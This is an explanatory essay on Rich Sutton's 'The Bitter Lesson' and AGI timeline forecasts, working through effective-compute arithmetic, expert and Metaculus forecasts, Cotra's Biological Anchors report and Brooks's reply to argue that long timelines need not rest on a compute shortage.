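# The Bitter Lesson and Long AGI Timelines

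## Sutton's bitter lesson and how AGI timelines are forecast

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation end up ahead of methods that rely on what people already know about a problem. AGI timelines are forecasts of when artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, will exist. The lesson bears on these forecasts because computation keeps getting cheaper. Some people infer that anyone who accepts the lesson and still expects AGI to take ten years or more must attribute the delay to a shortage of computation.

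### The essay and its cases

Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson" on 13 March 2019. He argues that "general methods that leverage computation" are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because the cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially. Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is one instance of this trend. Researchers mostly work as if the computation available to them were constant, which is nearly true over a single project. On that assumption, the obvious way to improve a program is to put human knowledge into it. But only slightly later, far more computation is available, and a method that can use it overtakes one that can't.

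Sutton grants that building in human knowledge and using more computation need not conflict. In practice they tend to, because time spent on one is taken from the other, and because hand-built knowledge complicates a program and makes extra computation harder to use. The lesson is bitter for researchers who see a cruder method beat the one they favoured.

Chess is the clearest example of this pattern. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching deeply through enormous numbers of possible continuations before each move. Sutton recalls that this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Researchers had put great effort into using human knowledge of the game to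 avoid search, and all of it proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. Success in Go also depended on self-play, in which a program plays against itself to learn a value function, an estimate of how good each position is, whereas learning had contributed little to Deep Blue.

In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others did much more computation with hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer the most likely sequence of sounds or words behind a recording. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades statistics and computation came to dominate all of natural language processing. Deep learning then used even less built-in knowledge and even larger training sets. Computer vision has a similar history.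 Early researchers looked for edges, solid shapes called generalized cylinders, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Modern neural networks use only convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and certain invariances, and they perform much better.

An early 2026 article on the economics site Econlib revisits Sutton's essay and adds two examples that support it. The first is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go without human openings or strategy and surpassed systems built on human expertise. The second is GPT-3 and its successors, which replaced linguists' rules with generic architectures, vast data and enormous computation, although Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of the lesson. Neither these examples nor Sutton's are a random sample. Sutton picked prominent cases in which researchers learned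 the lesson late, so his essay can't be used to estimate how often the knowledge-based approach held up.

Sutton identifies search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily", meaning that their results keep improving however much computation is added. Search uses computation to examine possibilities, and learning uses it to extract patterns from data or experience. Sutton argues that the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space, objects or symmetry, are too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity.

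### What Sutton left open

Sutton gives no date for AGI and no amount of computation that would be enough to reach it. The essay comes closest to a timescale when it says that computation grows over slightly more than the length of a research project, but that remark is about when computers get cheaper, not when they match people.

Sutton also does not claim that existing methods are enough. If anything, the essay's cases suggest that progress required both computation and a way to use it. Sutton writes that in speech recognition and the games, human-designed knowledge became a waste of time when massive computation arrived and "a means was found to put it to good use". The cost of computation fell throughout the twenty years between the chess and Go victories, but the Go programs still needed a learned value function. The essay ends with a wish for agents that "can discover like we can",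 which Sutton presents as a goal the field has not yet reached.

Readers often confuse the lesson with the stronger view that adding computation to today's models will eventually produce AGI. The Econlib piece comes close to doing so. It concludes that more scaling alone is unlikely to lead to superintelligence and that further progress will need human insight and better algorithms, and it presents this as a qualification of Sutton. A reader, Brent Buckner, replied below the piece that calling for better general learning algorithms does not refute the bitter lesson. Sutton's text supports Buckner, since Sutton objects to building in what people know about chess or speech, which is different from inventing a better way to learn.

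### What a forecast contains

A timeline forecast needs a definition of AGI, a start date and a probability distribution over the years that follow. Many published forecasts leave out at least one of these. A fairly complete example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest AGI question, answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

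For the panel, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert puts a 25% probability on it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

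The "if" lowers the experts' overall chance of AGI to roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065. Their chance therefore passes 50% around 2057, not 2050. These figures are rough, since the median answers to two questions don't strictly multiply. Other forecasters attach other conditions. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI scenarios, assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

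A long forecast puts AGI ten or more years after the date the forecast was made. In February 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools the predictions of many forecasters, was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That is a short forecast, but it would have been long if made in 2020.

AGI forecasts can differ by years depending on the definition, even when much the same people are forecasting. Metaculus runs one question on the first "weakly general" AI and another on the first "general" AI, each with close to two thousand forecasters. On one day in 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the weak version and November 2030 for the full version. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the weak version requires a single system to do things that a typical college graduate finds easy, including the maths section of the SAT read from an image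 and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The full version adds general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, thinks the full definition is too strict, because robotics lags behind, and too loose, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The gap can be far larger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 80,000 Hours review calls this puzzling, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Respondents may have imagined that people would keep some jobs that machines could do better, or they may not have thought very hard. The answers suggest that questions about "all tasks" and "all jobs" measure different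 things in practice. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

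Many forecasts rely on effective compute, which Sutton's essay does not measure. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance after finding better methods.

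Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it trains another with 400 units, using new methods that can match the old model's performance with a third of the compute. Training compute has grown fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute has grown twelvefold, to 400 × 3 = 1,200 units. This is how much compute the laboratory would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. A second year at the same rates would bring effective compute to 144 times the starting figure.

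These rates are close to the real ones. Sarma and colleagues cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of leading models grows fourfold to fivefold a year. *Что будет после AGI* ("What comes after AGI", 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, who estimates that algorithmic efficiency grew threefold to sixfold a year over the past decade, and effective compute tenfold or more.

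Only a small part of this growth is the trend Sutton wrote about. Genewein estimates that better chips have multiplied the computation a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year. Over ten years that compounds to roughly 58 times, while effective compute at Genewein's rate grows ten billion times. The rest comes from better algorithms and, above all in recent years, more spending. Econlib's essay suggests that people underestimated AI partly because they underestimated how much anyone would spend on it, and compares the build-up to the Manhattan Project, which sceptics had thought too expensive to be feasible. Spending can't keep multiplying the way chip prices can keep falling, so it matters which part of the growth a forecaster extrapolates.

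Researchers measure efficiency gains by how much less compute they need to reproduce performance that models already have. Effective compute counts these gains as extra compute, which assumes that they help as much with things no model can yet do. This may not hold. Still, effective compute is useful because it puts hardware, spending and better methods on one scale. The AI Futures Project used it in the first version of its forecasting model, which estimated the effective compute needed for an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model based that estimate on the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that an AI completes with a given success rate.

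### Why ten years is the boundary

Ten years was not always considered a long AGI timeline. Analysts of past predictions have noticed that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year, though Sarma and colleagues caution that the dataset behind this is small. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even among the people most worried about AI, the most extreme fears used to concern a point perhaps a decade away and now concern the next few years. The growth in compute makes a ten-year timeline contentious. Someone who expects no AGI by the end of 2036 has to believe either that effective compute will grow more slowly than Genewein's rate, or that a ten-billion-fold increase will not be enough.

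Published forecasts fall well to either side of that line. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI is moving fast and wants more time to prepare, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

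Metaculus forecasters give about a 75% chance that general AI will arrive before late October 2036, almost exactly ten years from now. The expert panel gives at most a 25% chance, because its estimate is 25% by 2039 even assuming AGI comes this century. The two questions use different definitions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

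A forecaster with a long median can also have real worries about the next few years. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. That is long by any definition used here, yet Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion of AI progress produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. On the same episode, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%.

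## The argument that a long forecast must rest on compute

Erdil's median of 2040 is the sort of forecast that the compute argument challenges. The argument infers a shortage of compute from any long forecast, in four steps:

1. In the long run, methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.
2. The computation available to AI developers keeps growing.
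3. AI will therefore reach human level once developers have enough computation.
4. So anyone who puts AGI ten or more years away must think that developers are still very far from having enough.

People can draw a weak or a strong conclusion from these steps. The weak one is that, because AI has improved quickly as compute has grown, anyone who expects another decade without AGI should be able to name what will hold it up. The strong one is that a shortage of compute is the only obstacle they can name. If the strong conclusion is right, a forecaster who accepts the bitter lesson but expects the delay to come from a missing idea, inadequate data or slow adoption by firms is inconsistent.

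Arguments close to the weak version go back several years. In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, an entry for the Future Fund's 2022 AI Worldview Prize, the pseudonymous writer porby put the median date for AGI at about 2030. Porby argued that trying to fit all the evidence into one self-consistent worldview "seems to force very weird conclusions". The evidence was mostly about how much AI had achieved with limited systems. A transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3, does a fixed amount of computation each time it runs, and it remembers nothing from earlier runs except what is in its input. Porby reasoned that if such a limited system could already do so much, a little more effort would produce large gains.

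Mowshowitz similarly wrote in November 2026 that anyone who gives no meaningful chance to superintelligence in 2027 is making a clear mistake. But Mowshowitz also accepts that timelines would lengthen if laboratories or governments agreed to slow development, a delay that would come from choice rather than a shortage of compute.

### Turning a late date into a compute gap

The strong version is easier to judge with numbers. Let the compute gap be the effective compute that AGI needs, divided by the effective compute of today's leading models. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, then

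years to AGI = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth)

The logarithms are there because growth compounds. At tenfold growth per year, a 1,000-fold gap takes three years to close, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

Ajeya Cotra used essentially this calculation in 2020 for the Biological Anchors report, the best-known AGI forecast of its time. Cotra estimated how fast effective compute was growing, then guessed how much AGI would need, partly by comparison with the computing capacity of the human brain. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes getting a date from these two figures as "a matter of simple division". Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, so it is the kind of long forecast that the strong version allows.

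Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year, the top of the range in Sarma and colleagues' review, and that algorithms become 3.5 times more efficient each year, near the bottom of Genewein's range. Effective compute then grows 17.5-fold a year, or about 12.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over ten years. Anyone who expects both trends to hold and AGI to arrive in 2036 is therefore claiming that AGI needs nearly three trillion times the effective compute of today's models.

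That claim is hard to defend, but a ten-year forecast doesn't depend on it if growth slows. At a combined growth of only 2× a year, ten years corresponds to a gap of about 1,000×. Fast growth followed by slow growth is perhaps more realistic, because developers can't keep raising their spending severalfold every year. Three more years at 17.5× would multiply effective compute by about 5,400, and seven years at 2× would multiply it by another 128. The combined factor is about 690,000, or nearly six orders of magnitude.

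| Compute gap | Years at 17.5× a year | Years at 2× a year | Years at 17.5× for three years, then 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 1 billion | 7.2 | 30 | 20.5 |
| 1 trillion | 9.7 | 40 | 30.5 |

Two people who agree that the gap is a millionfold can therefore disagree about whether it will close within ten years, depending on whether they expect the fast growth to last three years or five. Recent growth has been about as fast as the example assumes. Steve Newman reports in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that the world's AI computing capacity grew 1,000-fold between the start of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026. That works out at roughly fivefold a year, not counting gains from algorithms. Newman expects some of the conditions behind this growth to fade.

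The growth rate also depends on whether investors believe step 3. The research group Epoch AI points out in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that investors who believed the bitter lesson might be expected to put everything they had into compute. One economic model, GATE, even implies that the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI today, a result that Epoch AI considers dubious. Real investors hold back because the returns are uncertain and the costs are enormous. The second phase of Colossus, xAI's computing cluster, needed almost $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold increase would probably cost at least a thousand times as much. So if compute grows slowly, part of the reason may be that investors doubt that more of it would be enough. A forecaster who blames compute for a late date would then be relying indirectly on investors' doubts about the method.

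The same arithmetic applies to short forecasts. Someone who expects AGI within three years, with growth at 17.5× a year, is claiming that the gap is at most a factor of about 5,400. The bitter lesson supports neither that figure nor a gap of a trillion, because Sutton says nothing about its size.

Since nobody knows the size of the gap, a forecaster should spread probability over many possible sizes. Suppose a forecaster thinks it could be anything up to 15 orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely. The chance of AGI in a given year is then the number of orders of magnitude by which compute grows that year, divided by 15. That is about 8% in a year of 17.5× growth and 2% in a year of 2× growth. If three fast years are followed by slow ones, this forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance in the first three years and only another 14% in the next seven. The median is more than 15 years away.

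The spread of 15 orders of magnitude is invented, and a narrower one would give an earlier median. But the example shows that a compute-based forecast can be long and still carry a large near-term risk. Erdil's forecast also has a late median and a sizeable near-term risk, though Erdil may well have reached it by different reasoning.

### From a ranking to a date

The argument is weakest where it moves from step 1 to step 3. Sutton ranks methods, but it doesn't follow that the winning method will reach human level by any particular date, or that today's version will reach it at all. Sutton writes only that the breakthrough "eventually arrives".

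Go shows that the bitter lesson can take a long time to play out. In 1997, someone who fully accepted the lesson would have been right to expect that search and learning would eventually beat hand-coded Go programs, and that this would take more than ten years.

Step 3 also depends on compute being sufficient, but in Go it was only necessary, since the programs also needed a learned value function. Current AI companies provide a rough check on whether compute is sufficient. According to Newman, only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars that a cutting-edge model costs, and three of them have not succeeded. Newman attributes Meta's lack of success to internal dysfunction and constant changes of leadership. This is good evidence that money and chips alone don't produce a leading model. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the three may just be slow to apply methods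 that the leaders already have.

Another doubt concerns which problems the lesson covers. Drew Breunig points out in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) that chess has airtight rules, so it doesn't matter if a program finds an odd way to win. Chess is also easy to represent as data. By contrast, even if a company's managers could define good output precisely, they would still have to measure all the interactions that produce it, or the program would have no way to identify what it could change. The economist Brad DeLong raises the same doubt in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025). He accepts that compute plus general methods keeps winning but asks how far the set of suitable problems extends.

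Most of the evidence for the lesson comes from problems with a clear score, while AGI by definition has to handle work that lacks one. But predicting the next word of a text also has a clear score, and training on it produced systems that could do many things nobody had set as a goal. The boundary DeLong asks about may therefore lie further out than chess and Go suggest.

Some sceptics reject step 3. One of them, writing in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, does not believe that "blind iteration on the current paradigm" will lead to AGI any time soon. The sceptic thinks intelligence is sophisticated, while others think it is mostly brute force, and adds that settling this would require a longer discussion of how to read Sutton. The strong version of the argument does not work against such a person, who can reject its conclusion without contradiction because they never accepted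 that enough compute for present methods means AGI.

Defenders of step 3 have answers to the common claim that transformers lack something essential. A transformer that can write notes to itself and read them back can in principle carry out any computation. One that acts in the world also sees the consequences of its actions, which should help it learn about cause and effect. And evolution produced general intelligence without a designer. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that general methods can reach AGI, but they are little help in estimating when. It may be very hard to train a system to do what it can compute in principle, and evolution needed an immense amount of trial and error, which if anything leaves room for a very large gap between current systems and AGI.

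### Algorithmic progress inside the formula

The growth rate in the formula already includes better algorithms as well as training compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 44% of the 17.5-fold yearly growth, and compute accounts for the rest.

If the compute gap is a factor of ten million, developers close it in 5.6 years when both training compute and algorithmic efficiency keep growing. If algorithmic efficiency stops improving and training compute continues to grow fivefold a year, they need ten years. The forecast goes from short to long only because research slowed down, since the supply of compute is the same in both cases. Anyone who uses effective compute to defend the strong version has to explain why a research slowdown isn't a separate reason for a long forecast.

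One explanation is that compute drives research too. The 2025 paper *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as depending only on experiment compute, the compute that laboratories use to try out ideas. In this model, a shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress as well as training runs, so a research slowdown is the result of a compute shortage. The paper justifies the assumption as plausible and as a way to simplify the model. An appendix relaxes it by adding the labour of human researchers.

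This repair assumes that experiment compute is the only input, so adding researchers, whether people or AIs, doesn't speed up progress. The paper states that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity (or software-only intelligence explosion), in which AIs improve algorithms faster and faster without matching growth in hardware. The prospect of such an explosion is one of the main reasons that some people have very short forecasts. Someone who expects one thinks that research labour matters a great deal, and so can't also insist that only compute could cause a delay.

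A defender could also save the strong version by widening the meaning of "compute gap". With unlimited computation, very crude methods would probably work. For example, a computer powerful enough to rerun evolution would presumably arrive at general intelligence. In that sense the gap is always finite, and every missing idea counts as a shortage of the compute needed to do without it. The strong version is then true, but it no longer conflicts with anything a sceptic believes. A researcher who thinks AGI is one good idea away can agree that brute force would also work with 10<sup>20</sup> times more compute.

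InstructGPT, OpenAI's first model trained to follow instructions, shows how much the gap depends on the method. Someone who worked on the project tells the story in *The Bitterest Lesson* (2026), a blog post from the startup TypeSafe AI. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of internet text, but people wanted a system that did what they asked. OpenAI trained models more than 100 times smaller to do this, using a simple algorithm and very little compute, and they easily beat GPT-3 at it. TypeSafe AI estimates that developers who only scaled up text prediction would have needed roughly "GPT-7" to match these small models.

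By the rule of thumb that each whole-number generation takes about 100 times the compute of the one before, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-7 is 10<sup>8</sup>. At 17.5× a year, that takes more than six years to close. OpenAI closed it by choosing a better training target. The estimate extrapolates a long way from one chart, so the exact generation doesn't mean much. Still, it would be strange to say that GPT-3 failed to follow instructions for lack of compute, even though that was true in the wide sense.

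### Brooks's "A Better Lesson" and the answers to it

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a short reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019). Brooks does not deny that methods with more computation have been winning, but he objects that people who draw Sutton's conclusion count the human knowledge these methods save and overlook the human work they require elsewhere.

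One of his examples is convolution, which people designed into networks so that they would recognise an object wherever it appeared in an image. Brooks argues that a network that had to learn this from scratch would need many orders of magnitude more computation. He also mentions a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they perceive the colour as stable even when the light changes. Engineers could build this ability in, or they could collect and label enough images for the network to learn it. Brooks thinks both options put human knowledge into the network.

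He adds that people have to design the network and its training procedure for most problems, that a person can learn from a handful of examples where a network may need millions, and that only very large companies can afford the biggest training runs. Moore's law was also slowing, and computers need far more power than a brain. His better lesson is to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

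Sutton had already granted that convolution is one of the few built-in ideas to survive in computer vision, so he and Brooks both accept some built-in knowledge and disagree about how much. In 2020 a team at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, an image network that dropped most of the remaining built-in knowledge of how images work. It did a little worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on about 1.3 million images, and better after training on about 300 million. This supports Sutton's view that more general methods win in the end. It also supports Brooks's point about how much they require, since the more general network came out ahead only after training on over 200 times as many images.

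Brooks's worry about hardware has held up less well. He was right that progress in individual chips would not be enough and that the cost would concentrate AI in a few companies. But those companies paid, and total capacity still grew a thousandfold in a little over four years.

His point about training data, by contrast, has since been used to argue for a later AGI date. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes a writer who describes how AI companies pay people with doctorates, medical doctors and other experts to write questions and work through the answers, aiming at the exact abilities they want their models to have. The writer compares this to the era of expert systems, when companies paid experts to turn their thinking directly into code, and takes the need for so much expert-made material as a sign that the models "still lack the critical core of learning" that AGI must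 have. The writer moves slightly towards longer timelines as a result.

That is a serious problem for the strong version, because the argument starts from something very like Sutton's own lesson. If hand-built knowledge always plateaus, and companies are now adding it through training data, then a believer in the lesson has grounds to expect current progress to plateau too. The wrong method, rather than a lack of chips, would then cause the delay. A defender can reply that expert examples are only a temporary aid to a general learner, or that the companies will drop them once something more scalable works. Either may be true, but both replies are about how good today's methods are, and the strong version was supposed to make that question unnecessary.

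### When a new technique counts as confirmation

Defenders of the bitter lesson say that even an algorithm that beat the leading models with a small fraction of their compute would confirm the lesson. If the algorithm also scales, it will do even better with more compute, so the companies with the largest clusters will soon adopt it and pull ahead again. Defenders point to the models that learned to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Every major developer quickly adopted the technique, and those with the most compute gained the most from it. A newcomer with a better idea would need a year or two to build a comparable data centre, long enough for the established companies to copy the idea and scale it up.

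The defence works for the lesson itself because, as Buckner replied to the Econlib piece, better general algorithms don't refute it. But it counts against the strong version. If AGI needs a technique that nobody has found, its date depends on when somebody finds it, and developers may already have all the compute they need.

If AGI needs one missing idea, and researchers have a 10% chance of finding it each year, there is a 35% chance that it is still missing after ten years (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35). If AGI needs two such ideas, and nobody can look for the second until they have the first, the chance that at least one is still missing after ten years rises to about 74%. Neither calculation includes a compute gap, so under these assumptions a long forecast follows even if compute is unlimited.

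The 10% is made up, and it probably shouldn't stay constant. More experiment compute lets researchers test more ideas, and AI systems increasingly help with the testing, so the yearly chance may be rising. More compute could then shorten the wait a great deal even if a lack of compute isn't what causes it. We can't infer from the bitter lesson how many ideas are missing, if any.

Some forecasters believe in scaling but still forecast late dates, because of doubts that have little to do with compute. Matthew Barnett bases his forecast on compute in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, yet his median for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the whole economy, is 20 to 30 years after the time of writing. His date is late because he allows for other delays, including the substantial regulation he expects, and for the chance that his model is wrong.

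Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* bases its late date on revenue. It assumes that the AI industry's revenue growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes around 1.4 times as long as the last. If the next one takes a year, five doublings take about eleven and a half years instead of five. Epoch AI says the 30% isn't crucial, since any slowdown on top of the exponential trend would lead to a multi-decade forecast. A defender of the compute argument could answer that revenue pays for chips, so slow revenue growth eventually means slow growth in compute. But the forecast still starts from how much customers will pay for AI, not from how much compute AGI needs.

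Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has a different reason for doubt. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), he agreed that models will be superhuman at engineering large GPU clusters within a few years, and that this will make experiments far easier. But he doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature". He thinks good ideas may become much more valuable than good execution in software, because execution will be cheap.

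Cotra's 2020 forecast put AGI in the 2050s because of the amount of compute AGI seemed to need. Alexander finds that most estimates now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come from people who expect the current paradigm to prove fruitless. These people reject step 3, so the charge of inconsistency, which was aimed at late forecasts, does not apply to most of the forecasters who now give the latest dates.

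## Forecasts that are long because compute is limited

Cotra's Biological Anchors report is the clearest example of a long forecast that is consistent with the compute argument. Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, assumed that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually work. Since then, developers' compute and the efficiency with which they use it have grown much faster than she expected. Anyone who now forecasts another ten years without AGI because compute is limited probably has to expect that growth to slow.

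### How Cotra arrived at the 2050s

Cotra asked in which year a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model that could do nearly all cognitive work would probably qualify, though "transformative" doesn't mean quite the same thing as AGI. She considered only one route, training a single enormous model. Epoch AI describes this as an unusually brute-force approach, so the result can serve as a soft upper bound on the date. Holden Karnofsky defends the method in similar terms in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard.

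To estimate how much compute such a model needs, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce one. One estimate, the lifetime anchor, counts what a brain computes between birth and the age of 32. Another, the evolution anchor, counts everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons, assuming that about 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm. The two totals differ by 13 orders of magnitude.

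Cotra put most of her weight on three anchors between these extremes, which combine the brain's processing speed with what researchers know about training neural networks. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumes that a transformative model performs about 10<sup>16</sup> operations for each second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain. Existing networks perform a fairly predictable number of operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), so a model of that speed would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The compute needed to train it is then

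training compute = F × H × KP<sup>α</sup>

where F is the number of operations per second of experience, P is the number of parameters, and KP<sup>α</sup> is the number of training examples that a network of that size needs, with K and α estimated from theory and experiments.

H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before it can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It is a property of the training problem and differs from the time horizon of a finished model. Cotra gives the example of a model that answers customer service calls, whose horizon is at most a few minutes, and probably much less, because most of the skill lies in producing sensible English from one word to the next. But a transformative model may need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations, and the horizon for learning those could be years.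 Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Because training compute is proportional to H, this range alone spreads the compute estimate over nine orders of magnitude. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor uses the same speed but assumes a long horizon and only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra then gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% of the weight in case all of them were too low.

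For the other half of the forecast, Cotra estimated how fast developers could afford more compute. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years and that the price of computation halves every two and a half years until it has fallen about a millionfold. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. At these rates, effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year (1.3 × 1.32 × 1.41).

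The last column below applies that rate to each anchor, starting from the roughly 10<sup>23</sup> operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Year reached at 2.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | 2033 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% | 2044 |
| Genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | 2046 |
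| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | 2050 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% | 2057 |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2067 |

These dates are cruder than Cotra's own calculation, which gave each anchor a wide spread and allowed for a burst of spending before 2025 and later limits on prices and budgets. Still, the medium-horizon anchor gives a date close to her median of 2052. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

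### Why the date now looks too late

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a model that added a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, reports Davidson's estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Adding the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But Cotra's omission of it can't be the main reason her date looks late. As Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, even 2043 now seems on the late side, and as of early 2026 AI had barely begun to speed up its own development.

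In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with what had happened, and most of the comparison applies to Cotra too. Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, in which effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Each year developers had 3.6 times as much compute as the year before, and better algorithms made it 3.0 times as efficient. At that rate the medium-horizon anchor falls in 2031 instead of 2050.

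A little over half of the difference between 2.4× and 10.7×, on a logarithmic scale, comes from algorithms. Cotra assumed they improve by about 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. Perhaps another fifth comes from the length of training runs, which Epoch AI finds has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Neither Cotra nor Davidson included it. Alexander thinks their forecasts of spending and chip prices were pretty close, which is impressive given how few people expected the data-centre boom.

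Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two or three years. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark like AlexNet's, but not for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. But later research found that the measured speed of progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings there, while frontier AI had far more room to improve.

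Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. But if she had kept the 16-month figure instead of adjusting it, the medium-horizon anchor would have moved only from 2050 to about 2043, still about twelve years later than the measured rates imply.

In a discussion at Astral Codex Ten, one commenter suggests that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's conclusion, and that a higher figure for algorithmic progress would have led to changes elsewhere in the forecast to keep the date respectable. Another replies that only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so Cotra had little freedom to choose a different number. The first commenter answers that when Cotra shortened her own forecast to 2040, in 2022, she listed about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithms. So she did have room to reach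 an earlier date, although we can infer little from this about why she didn't use it.

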